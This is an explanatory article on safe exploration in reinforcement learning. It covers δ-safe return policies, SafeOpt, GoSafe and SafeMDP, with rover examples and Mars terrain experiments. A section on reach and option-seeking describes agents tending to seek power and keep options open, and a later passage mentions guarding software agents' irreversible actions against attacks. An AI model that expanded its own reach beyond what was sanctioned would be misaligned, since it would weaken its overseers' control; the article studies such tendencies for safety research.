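# Safe exploration constraints and how far a learning agent can expand its reach

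## Exploration, reach and the idea of a limit

Safe exploration is a branch of reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a program-controlled robot) learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. The agent cannot learn what an action does until it has tried that action or a similar one, and some actions do damage the first time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accident risks in machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Safe exploration methods limit which untried actions an agent may take. Researchers in robotics and control developed most of these methods for machines whose state can be described by a few numbers, such as position and speed. The state of an AI agent that writes code or browses the web cannot be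 described this way, so none of the results apply to it without further argument.

### A rover on six squares

The usual model of a learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

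As an example, a rover moves along a strip of six squares, A to F from west to east, at heights 2, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 4. The squares are the states, and the actions are to move west, move east or stay. The rover can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time. If it attempts a steeper climb, it stays where it is. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) used the same rule for a larger grid in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Every transition in this example is certain, but on loose sand a move might fail one time in ten, and the model would then include that probability. Square B has a rock worth studying, and the rover earns a reward of 1 for each time step it spends there. No reward on the strip exceeds 5.

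A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. "Head for B and stay there" is a policy. If the rover had the whole map, it could calculate the best policy. It has to learn because it has never been east of C and has no record of the heights or rewards there.

### Why a learner has to try things

A rover that parks on B collects 1 at every step and never finds out whether D has a better rock. A crude remedy is to pick a random action now and then. A more deliberate one is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting states or trying actions the agent knows little about. R-max, a well-known algorithm of this type, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected total of reward plus bonus.

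If the rover stays on B for two more steps, it earns 2. If it moves to C and then over the edge into D, it earns 0 and then a bonus of 5, with another bonus available at E. So the rover drives over the edge. D is at height 1 and C is at height 3, so the rover cannot climb out and never gets back to the rock it already had.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation of a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, a rover exploring with no safety limit soon got stuck in a crater. They trace the failure to an assumption behind most exploration algorithms that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is final. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberate exploration could do more harm than random actions, because an agent may pursue a bad plan coherently over a long period.

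*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) deals with agents whose performance approaches the best possible, given enough time, in whatever environment they face. Such an agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. The general theorem assumes that the environment never settles into giving near-maximal reward for ever, because an agent that recognised this could stop exploring. Real learners stop exploring long before "infinitely often", so the result does not predict what a given robot will do. It does show that a method that keeps the agent safe in an unknown environment has to leave some of that environment untried, and may miss the best policy as a result.

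### Reach and option-seeking

An agent's reach is the set of states it can get to from its current state with the actions available to it. From A, B or C, the rover can reach the five squares A to E, but F is too high to climb. From D or E, it can reach only those two squares, so going down the drop at C cuts its reach from five squares to two.

Option-seeking means preferring actions that keep more future states within reach, whatever the final goal. We can expect it because options help with most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the examples of money, which is useful for many purposes, and a physically restrained person, who can pursue few. They formally measure power by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state across many possible goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares an agent locked in a small room with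 one that has the key and can soon affect the world outside. An agent's designers might prefer that it not get into such positions. For example, a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics is a hazard even if it never intends to use the water there.

A limit on exploration seems to restrict both what an agent can reach and what it can learn. It removes actions, so the agent can no longer reach any state that requires a forbidden action. It also keeps the agent from learning about routes it has not tried. If designers know that a region is safe, and that even the worst action inside it does bounded or reversible harm, they can let the agent explore freely there without worrying about the rest.

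The rover shows why this hope needs testing. Forbidding the drop at C cuts the rover's reach from five squares to three. Yet a rover that cared only about keeping its options open would refuse the drop even without the limit, because it could not return to A, B or C after going down. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) treats a state as safe for an agent when the agent can achieve a wide range of futures from it, because the agent can still act to avert a bad outcome. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent rewarded for being able to reach many states would avoid irreversible side effects, but would also have a reason to interfere with events around it. Protecting the agent and protecting others from it are separate aims, and engineers designed many of these limits to protect the agent.

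### What a limit restricts, and how firmly

The simplest limit is on states. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), gives the lane of a self-driving car as an example of a set of safe states. It also describes limits on actions, such as the most that a motor can deliver. Often the two have to be combined, because an action that is harmless in one state can be disastrous in another. For example, the rover can safely drive east at A, but doing so at C would be disastrous. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, by Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), therefore defines its limit over pairs of a state and an action.

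Moldovan and Abbeel argue that even this is not enough, and that safety is a property of whole policies. Suppose that each crossing of a certain ridge carries a 2% risk of getting trapped. A policy that crosses fifty times then has a risk of about 64%, compared with 2% for a policy that crosses once. Both policies take the same action at the same ridge, so a list of safe state–action pairs can't distinguish them, but a limit on the total risk of a policy can.

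Limits also differ in how strong a guarantee they provide. Suppose the rover should limit its time in the hollow formed by D and E, and let C be the number of time steps it spends there in one run.

| Promise | Condition | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | C = 0 in every run | Those that cannot enter the hollow |
| With probability at least 1 − δ | Pr(C = 0) ≥ 1 − δ | Those that enter it in at most a share δ of runs |
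| On average | E[C] ≤ d | Those whose average time there is at most d steps |

Here δ is a small number the designer picks, such as 0.01, and d is a cost budget, a ceiling on the expected total cost.

The promise on average is the easiest to misread. Suppose d is 1 and there is a ramp at the edge of the hollow. One policy enters the edge of the hollow for one step in every run and leaves by the ramp. Another stays clear in 99 runs out of 100 and is trapped for 100 steps in the other. Both have an average cost of 1, but only the second loses rovers. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) objects that a policy can have a small expected cost and still leave a real chance of an unsafe run.

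A tight enough limit on average cost does guarantee a probabilistic limit. Since C counts whole steps, the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its average, so a budget of d = δ guarantees that C = 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. The converse does not hold, because the policy that gets trapped once in 100 runs meets the probabilistic limit for δ = 0.01, yet its average cost is 100 times the budget of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a designer can choose the cost so that the average limit implies the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

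It also matters whether a safety guarantee covers one step or a whole run. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety step by step. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and failures are independent, a run of 100 steps is free of failures only about 37% of the time. For some hazards, the total over the run matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which can use energy at varying rates as long as the total stays below what the battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Designers can limit the average total or set a stricter requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the total must stay under its threshold with probability 1.

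One safety guarantee can also be nested inside another. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. They state explicitly that this does not guarantee that each actual run stays within the budget.

### Safe while learning, or safe when finished

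A final policy can be safe even if the agent wrecked a dozen rovers while learning it. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for problems with a cost budget ensure safety only once learning has converged, and may exceed the budget before then. In the strict sense of safe exploration, which Yang and colleagues use, every intermediate policy must be safe as well as the final one. They also rule out halting the experiment just before something goes wrong, because in their setting an interaction must continue until the task is done.

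Whether the stricter requirement of safety during learning is worthwhile depends on where the agent learns. In a good simulator, crashes do no harm, so only the finished policy needs to be safe. Yang and colleagues make this point and add that accurate simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. An agent that trains in simulation and then keeps learning in the real world is exploring again, so the limit has to hold from its first real action.

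### What has to be known beforehand

Every method needs some prior knowledge to keep the agent safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. They therefore assume a safe seed, a set of states and actions known to be safe before learning begins. For the rover, the seed might be the single square A with the action "stay". Other methods start from a policy known to be safe, or from a rough model of the environment with a bound on its error. Engineers may take such a model from a simulator or old data.

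To leave its safe seed, an agent needs an assumption that links the states it has tried to those it has not. On terrain, this could be a bound on how fast the slope changes. Suppose a rover can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, and its operators know that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees from one square to the next. A reading of 1 degree then guarantees at most 3 degrees on the next square and 5 on the one after. The square beyond that could have a slope of 7 degrees, so it stays off limits until the rover takes a reading closer to it. Without such a bound, a flat square could lie next to a sheer drop, so no untried square could count as safe. Turchetta and colleagues get their link from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar states have similar values.

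Yang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an agent needs such assumptions to keep expanding its safe zone. Once the agent has the largest safe zone that its model of the world supports, it can expand the zone only by ruling out some outcome that the model still allows outside the zone. The agent takes all its measurements inside the zone, so they can rule out such an outcome only if there is some continuity between inside and outside.

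A safety certificate, meaning a proof that a region or policy is safe, always depends on two assumptions: that the starting states were safe, and that the presumed link between tried and untried states exists. People have to supply both, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* objects that explicit safe regions tend to be task-specific and need a lot of human input. Providing that input is manageable for a helicopter with a programmed routine for gaining height near the ground. For an agent that runs a power grid, there may be too many possible failures for anyone to list.

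A limit of this kind starts as a small region with a rule for enlarging it. Designers generally want the region to grow, because an agent cannot accomplish anything if it is too small. This raises two questions. Does confining exploration to regions verified as safe stop an agent from seeking options, or does it only determine the order in which the agent acquires them? And when a limit does restrain an agent, does it last as agents become more capable and developers compete with rivals who may loosen their own limits?

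## Being able to return

A rover that drops from C to D is undamaged, but it can never get back to A, B or C. Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition of safety on this kind of loss. The proofs that R-max and similar algorithms explore efficiently depend on the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, which Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodicity. Since real machines can break or get stuck, they keep the exploration bonus but let the agent choose only among policies that leave it able to return.

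### Safe at level δ

Requiring a certain return would rule out nearly everything, because there is almost always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck wrecks the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the designer choose how likely a return has to be. Imagine that the operators may recall the rover at any time, for example because fuel is running low. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

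E_β [ Pr( the agent reaches s₀ | P, π_o until T, then π_r ) ] ≥ δ.

The terms are as follows:

- s₀ is the home state.
- π_o is the outbound policy, which the agent follows while exploring.
- T is the recall time. It is random, with the same chance 1 − γ of arriving at each step. If γ is 0.999, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.
- π_r is the return policy, which takes over at T.
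- P stands for the transition probabilities of the real world, which the agent does not know. Its belief β gives a probability to each world that might be the real one, and E_β averages over those worlds.
- δ is the safety level. It is the probability of getting home, so a higher δ is stricter. (In the earlier table of promises, δ stood for a small risk.)

A designer who sets δ to 0.98 accepts a 2% chance that a recalled rover cannot get home.

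### Three simpler definitions that fail

The safety of a state or action can depend on the policy that uses it, as with the ridge that one policy crosses once and another fifty times. Marking some states or actions as unsafe and letting the agent do as it likes elsewhere therefore works poorly. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state B. One then moves back and forth and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats a different action until it ends in a dead end, which happens with probability 1. Since both policies use B, a designer cannot label B itself safe or unsafe. The designer could forbid the repeated action, but that would also rule out any policy that takes it once at a small risk.

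The definition of δ-safety uses a single return policy and averages its success over all possible worlds, because the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Requiring only that every possible world contain some way home would be too weak. In a simplified version of Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two gullies lead out of a crater. One leads home and the other ends in a pit, and the rover's map doesn't show which is which. The crater meets the weaker requirement, since a return policy exists in either world. But the rover has to pick a gully without knowing which one leads home, so it gets home only half the time.

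Averaging the worlds first and then planning in the average one can overestimate the rover's chance of getting home, although it would take less computation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the last slope before home is firm and the rover can always climb it, and a 20% chance that it is loose and the rover never can. In the average world, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get home eventually. In reality, the rover has a 20% chance of never getting home, because if one attempt fails, the slope is loose and all later attempts will fail too.

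### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle, into a question about getting home. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the task is to find out whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all. In the matching environment, the way home has one stage per clause. Each stage has three doors, and a door opens only if its part of the clause is true. The agent's belief gives every assignment the same probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

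The difficulty comes from not knowing the world. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel show that if the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Their way around the hardness result is to plan in the average world after all, but with a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. For action a in state s, the penalty is

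σ(s, a) = Σ E_β [ min( 0, P(s′) − E_β[P(s′)] ) ],

where P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. If all the possible worlds agree about the action, σ is 0. On the doubtful slope it is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the average world with these penalties never overstates the chance of getting home.

The calculation then has two steps:

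1. Find the best return policy in the penalised average world. This gives every state a value v, a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there. At the foot of the slope, an attempt costs 0.32, succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the rover where it was. So v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6.
2. Find the outbound policy with the highest expected reward plus bonus, among those for which the expected v at the moment of recall, less the penalties collected on the way out, is at least δ.

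After every move, the agent updates its belief and repeats both steps.

The true chance of getting up the slope is 0.8, so the method treats failure as twice as likely as it is. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their terrain experiments. In one small grid, the agent can return from a move east with probability 0.8, but their explorer makes the move only if δ is 0.6 or lower. Some δ-safe policies fail the stricter condition, so the agent misses what it would have learned from them.

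### Grid worlds and a patch of Mars

In the first experiment, the rover explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, all equally likely. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the surrounding squares, and it gets a larger bonus for moves that would reveal more unseen squares. In Moldovan and Abbeel's illustrations, an explorer with no safety condition gets stuck before seeing the whole map, while the safe explorer sees all of it. In one grid, the safe explorer first rejects a move because it knows of no way back, then accepts the move after seeing more of the map. Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the explorers on random grids with some squares walled off, ranging from 1,000 runs on 10-by-10 grids to 20 runs on 40-by-40 grids. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than the explorers with no safety condition.

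The second experiment uses heights that a spacecraft measured from orbit, for the same patch of Mars where the unconstrained rover got stuck in a crater. Each state is a square of 20 by 20 metres. The rover can move to a neighbouring square if the slope is no steeper than 45 degrees down or 5 degrees up. It also measures heights itself, more precisely at short range. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and success was measured by how much the entropy of the height map fell, which is the amount of uncertainty the rover removed.

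| Safety condition | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

No policy met the condition at δ = 1. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the simpler test in the average world, without penalties, the rover did as badly at a level of 0.98 as with no condition.

The safe rover learned more than twice as much as one that could not recognise a trap. Among the safe rovers, those with looser limits explored more. The rover at δ = 0.70 removed nearly five times as much uncertainty as the one at 0.98, but its limit allows up to a 30% chance that it cannot return when recalled. Moldovan and Abbeel report only one result for each value of δ, all on the same piece of terrain, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to luck.

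The rover also starts out knowing which slopes it can climb, and only has to find out where they are. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, object that the method assumes a known function that turns observable features of a state into transition probabilities.

### Risk over a long run

The recall time strongly affects how strict δ-safety is. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, so a robot that maximises its average per trip goes through the crowd, where someone will almost certainly destroy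 it eventually.

Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a second sense. They call a stream of rewards ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many separate runs. A state that the agent cannot leave, such as destruction, can make the two averages differ. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, also concludes that the expected return is the wrong objective for tasks without restarts, because the law of large numbers does not apply to a single run.

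Whether a δ-safe robot has to avoid the crowd depends on how soon the recall comes. If it comes after 1,000 steps on average, or about 100 trips, a robot that always takes the direct route has about a 50% chance of still being intact at the recall, so the policy fails at δ = 0.98. If the recall comes after 10 steps on average, the chance is about 99% and the same policy passes.

Replanning can also weaken the guarantee, because Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm treats "home" as the state the agent is in when it replans, rather than the place where the mission began. At δ = 1 this is harmless, since an agent that can undo every leg can retrace the whole journey. But at δ = 0.98, the delivery robot could plan one trip through the crowd followed by a rest, which meets the constraint, and then make the same plan again the next day. Repeated often enough, these acceptable plans add up to the policy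 that the definition rejects. Roderick and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires the agent, with high probability, never to take a dangerous action, however long it runs.

### What a way home leaves out

An agent that can return may never do so, because the definition requires only that a return policy exist. The agent does not have to use that policy unless someone recalls the agent. A coin game from Baumann and colleagues illustrates this. A player starts with 100 and stakes some share of their wealth on each toss, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% of it on tails. If the player stakes everything every time, wealth averaged over all possible runs grows by 5% per round, but the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round and eventually falls to almost nothing. Yet the player could get back to 100 from any sum, however small, by staking only a quarter of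 it each time, since wealth then grows slowly in the long run.

The basic definition also has no deadline for the return, although Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version with one.

An agent can do harm on the way and still return. Suppose the rover crushes an instrument and then drives home. If its state consists only of its position, it has returned. If its designers add the instrument's condition to the state, the rover cannot get back to its starting state after crushing it. But if they add every lasting change, a rover that leaves tracks in the dust can never return. Even a complete description of the final state would omit harm that leaves no trace, such as pain that has passed. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and a proof of returnability assumes that this decision has already been made.

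Roderick and colleagues count a way back only if none of its actions has a negative reward. Turchetta and colleagues similarly require a safe return to the previous safe set. In Roderick and colleagues' version, the agent must know from the start which actions are immediately dangerous, and it learns which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later.

A returnability condition also excludes some safe places. Roderick and colleagues call a safe region with no safe exit a "safe island", and they keep the agent off such islands because it could get stuck on one and perform poorly forever. The condition therefore protects the agent's options as well as the machine. This precaution is sensible when the agent knows little about the island, but it would keep a Mars rover from the best rocks if they lay in a valley with no way out.

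### Reversing an action and resetting the scene

Reversibility is narrower and concerns whether the agent can get back to the state it was in just before a given action. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates this from experience. After an action, the agent checks whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps, scores the action 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and keeps a running average. The average settles at how often the agent does return, which may be far below how often it could. A rover that always drives east would score every move as irreversible, even on flat ground. The agent also has to take an irreversible action before it can score one, so the estimate alone cannot prevent the first accident.

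*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a measure closer to Moldovan and Abbeel's. It defines the reachability of a state as the probability that the best available policy ever reaches it, and a variant gives lower scores to states that take longer to reach. This measure captures what the agent could do, but computing it requires finding the best policy first.

In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns by practice how to return to its starting conditions. One policy attempts the task, and a second, the reset policy, tries to restore those conditions. Before each action, the agent checks the value that the reset policy assigns to it. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value estimates the probability that a reset would succeed. When the value is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the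 reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the threshold and the agent can explore further.

The threshold works much like δ, but the agent doesn't need a map or a belief over possible worlds. This lets the method handle simulated robots with many joints, where exact planning is infeasible. The agent also goes back after each attempt, rather than only being able to.

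In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. A hard reset is one in which a person has to put things back. On a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and earned a higher reward in the end. The method offers no guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the values can be wrong for unfamiliar states and that an imperfect reset policy may miss a danger early in training, when the agent most needs the warning. They therefore train several estimates of the values, and a cautious designer can have the agent drop an action if any estimate is too low.

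### Undoing the actions of software agents

Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee needs a list of states and a belief about every transition, so it does not apply to AI agents built on large language models, but the question of whether an agent can undo its actions still does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes such an agent's context, which operators can always roll back by deleting the latest text, from its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly reverse. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, rollback is the rarest capability in these systems. Rollback of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still.

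In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 software tools into five levels of reversibility. They tested a guard that uses these levels on recorded runs of AI agents. In all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the guard paused that action. A rule that only separates reading from writing caught 18. The guard added nine requests for approval over 1,209 harmless runs. Assigning the levels takes judgement, and an AI-assisted reviewer agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings. Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo changes to files, databases and web browsers. Whether they could depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since.

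## Certifying each new step with a statistical model

Being able to return keeps an agent from getting stuck, but its next step could still do damage. Moldovan and Abbeel specify from the start which slopes their rover can climb. Often, though, nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, so the agent has to judge an untried step from measurements it took nearby. One family of methods does this with a Gaussian process, enlarging the safe set a little at a time. There are proofs that, with high probability, nothing unsafe ever enters the set under these methods.

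### A prediction with an error band

Suppose an engineer is tuning a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 3. Each position s has a safety margin f(s), which the engineer can measure only by running the machine there. A position is safe if its margin is at least a threshold h.

A Gaussian process predicts the margins at positions the engineer has not tried. It treats the margins at any group of positions as random quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the margins at two positions, from nearly 1 for neighbours to nearly 0 for distant positions. After some readings, the model predicts a margin μ(s) for every position, with a standard deviation σ(s) that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

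The formulas are short if there is only one reading and it is exact. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. Let y be the reading, and let k be the kernel's value between the measured position and s. Then

μ(s) = k·y and σ(s) = √(1 − k²).

If the reading is 1, a nearby position with k = 0.8 has a predicted margin of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A distant position with k = 0.1 has a predicted margin of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.995, so the engineer knows hardly more about it than before the reading.

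The error band runs from l(s) = μ(s) − βσ(s) to u(s) = μ(s) + βσ(s), where the multiplier β sets its width. A safety proof needs a band that contains the true margin at every position and after every reading, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much more demanding than an ordinary 95% interval, which covers one prediction at a time. (Here δ is a small risk of failure. In the definition of δ-safe policies, it was the probability of getting home.)

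### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published SafeOpt in 2015. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible. In the original version, the engineer wants to maximise the same quantity that has to stay above the threshold. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the algorithm in full. It needs a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. Each round has five steps:

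1. Update the error band at every position. If an earlier band had a tighter limit on either side, keep that limit, so that the safe set never shrinks.
2. Add a position s to the safe set if some position s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. Find the expanders, the safe positions whose measurement could bring further positions into the safe set. A position s′ is an expander if u(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s outside the set.
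4. Find the safe positions that might be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe position's lower bound.
5. Measure at the position from steps 3 and 4 that has the widest band.

Step 2 is pessimistic because it uses the lowest margin the data allow. Step 3 optimistically works out what the agent could certify if the next reading were as high as the data allow. This optimism affects only where the agent measures, and the agent always measures inside the safe set.

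Let h = 0 and L = 1, and suppose the lower bound at position 0 is 0.6. The margin can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so every position up to 0.6 is safe. The engineer measures at 0.5 and gets a lower bound of 0.4, which extends the safe set to 0.9. The margin at 0.5 may well be smaller than at 0, but the measurement still helps because 0.5 is closer to the edge of the safe set.

Position 0.8 is now in the safe set. Its own band might run from −0.3 to 0.9, but the bound at 0.5 guarantees that the margin at 0.8 is at least 0.1. A very good reading at 0.8 could certify positions up to 1.7, so it is an expander. Position 0 is not an expander if its upper bound is 0.7, because even the best possible reading there would only certify positions that are already safe. The engineer therefore measures at 0.8. If the margin there turns out to be 0.15, the safe set grows only to 0.95 at most.

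StageOpt, a 2018 successor by Sui and colleagues, first expands the safe set and only then looks for the best position inside it. Bottero, Luis and colleagues write in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that the Lipschitz constant both algorithms need is difficult to set in practice. Their algorithm instead classifies positions using only the error band, and measures wherever a reading would reveal the most about whether some other position is safe.

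### Safe regions beyond a gap

Suppose the margin on the dial is positive up to 1.5, negative between 1.5 and 2, and positive again up to 3, with the best setting at 2.5. SafeOpt never crosses the negative gap from below it to find that setting. If s′ is any safe position below the gap, z is a point inside it, and s is any position above it, then the margin at s′ must be less than L·d(s′, z), because the margin at z is below 0. That is less than L·d(s′, s), because s is further from s′ than z is. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the true margin, so l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) stays negative however often the engineer measures. With a second dial, the engineer might be able to go around the gap, but only if a safe route existed.

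Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, try to reach such islands by exploiting the time a bad setting takes to do damage. A robot with a bad controller does not usually fail at once. It first drifts towards a dangerous state, and a monitor can switch to a different controller before it gets there. GoSafe has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt on the controller's settings, always starting the robot from the same state.
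2. Try safe combinations of settings and starting states, to learn which controllers can keep the robot safe from which states.
3. Try settings from anywhere on the dial, including ones that may be unsafe. If the robot comes to the border of the states from which a known controller can rescue it, switch to that controller and record the trial as stopped.

When a trial succeeds, the algorithm adds its setting to the safe set, and the first two stages explore the area around it. The algorithm may also repeat a stopped trial later, once it knows how to rescue the robot from more states. Baumann and colleagues prove a safety guarantee similar to SafeOpt's. They also prove that GoSafe finds the best safe controller overall, provided that this controller never takes the robot to the border of the largest region where a rescue is possible. The algorithm would always stop a controller that passes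 through riskier states, even if it would lead to a good result.

A test of GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, tuned two of the controller's settings. SafeOpt ran for 20 trials and stayed in its initial region. GoSafe then spent 100 trials learning where it could rescue the pole, and afterward searched the full range of settings. It had to stop most of the trials in this search, but it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. GoSafe needed several times as many trials as a method that tolerates failures, which found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

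GoSafe lets the agent try policies that nobody has certified, as long as it stays in states from which it can be rescued. This works only if danger develops slowly enough for the monitor to react, so it doesn't protect against actions that do their damage at once, such as sending a payment.

### From a dial to a rover

An engineer can turn a dial straight to any safe position, but a rover has to drive to the place it wants to measure and get away again afterwards. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, adapts SafeOpt to this case. It assumes that the rover knows where each action leads and that actions never go astray. The rover does not know the safety feature r(s), which has to stay at or above h in every state it visits. In each round, a new state has to pass three tests:

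- **Safe:** the Lipschitz rule certifies it from a state in the previous safe set.
- **Reachable:** a single action takes the rover there from the previous safe set.
- **Returnable:** the rover can get back to the previous safe set, in any number of moves, through certified states only.

If the drop from C to D on the six-square strip did no damage, D would pass the first two tests but fail the third. A certified square two moves away fails the second test but can join the safe set in a later round.

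The rover picks the expander with the widest error band, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a reading and updates the model. It stops when the band at every expander is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. SafeMDP takes much less computation than the search for δ-safe policies because it handles the safety of a state separately from the routes to and from it.

Under the main theorem, two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The rover never visits a state below the threshold. And after a finite number of readings, its safe set contains every state that any algorithm could certify from the same seed with measurements accurate to ε, and no state that would be out of reach even with perfect measurements. Turchetta and colleagues call this complete safe exploration.

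According to the theorem, caution delays the rover but does not make its final safe set smaller. The terrain, the seed and the accuracy of the readings limit the size of that set. SafeMDP also expands the safe set whether or not any task needs the extra ground.

GoOSE, which the same three researchers published in 2019, expands the safe set only as needed to reach a goal. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which builds on GoOSE, explains how it works. A separate exploration algorithm, which need not take safety into account, proposes a state to visit. If that state is in the safe set, the agent goes there. If not, the agent looks for states that might be safe and that seem useful for reaching the goal. It then takes measurements at certified states close enough to show whether those candidates are safe. How far the agent's reach grows therefore depends on which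 states the exploration algorithm proposes.

### The test on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb on one side and a crater it could not leave on another. It could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the test used a threshold of 25 degrees for caution. Each version of the rover ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action.

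| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
| No returnability test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

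The rover with no safety threshold still checked that it could return, but its movement model assumed flat terrain on Mars, so it seemed able to return from every square. The rover with no expanders measured wherever its predictions were most uncertain, and many of those measurements could not have enlarged the safe set.

The test covers a single piece of terrain. Turchetta and colleagues report that they had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration at this map's resolution. They could do so because a simulated rover can fail without consequences, but a mission team would have to choose these settings before the first drive.

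### The proven band and the band in use

The theorem holds only if the error band is wide enough. SafeMDP's band extends √β_t standard deviations on each side of the prediction, and the theorem requires

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ).

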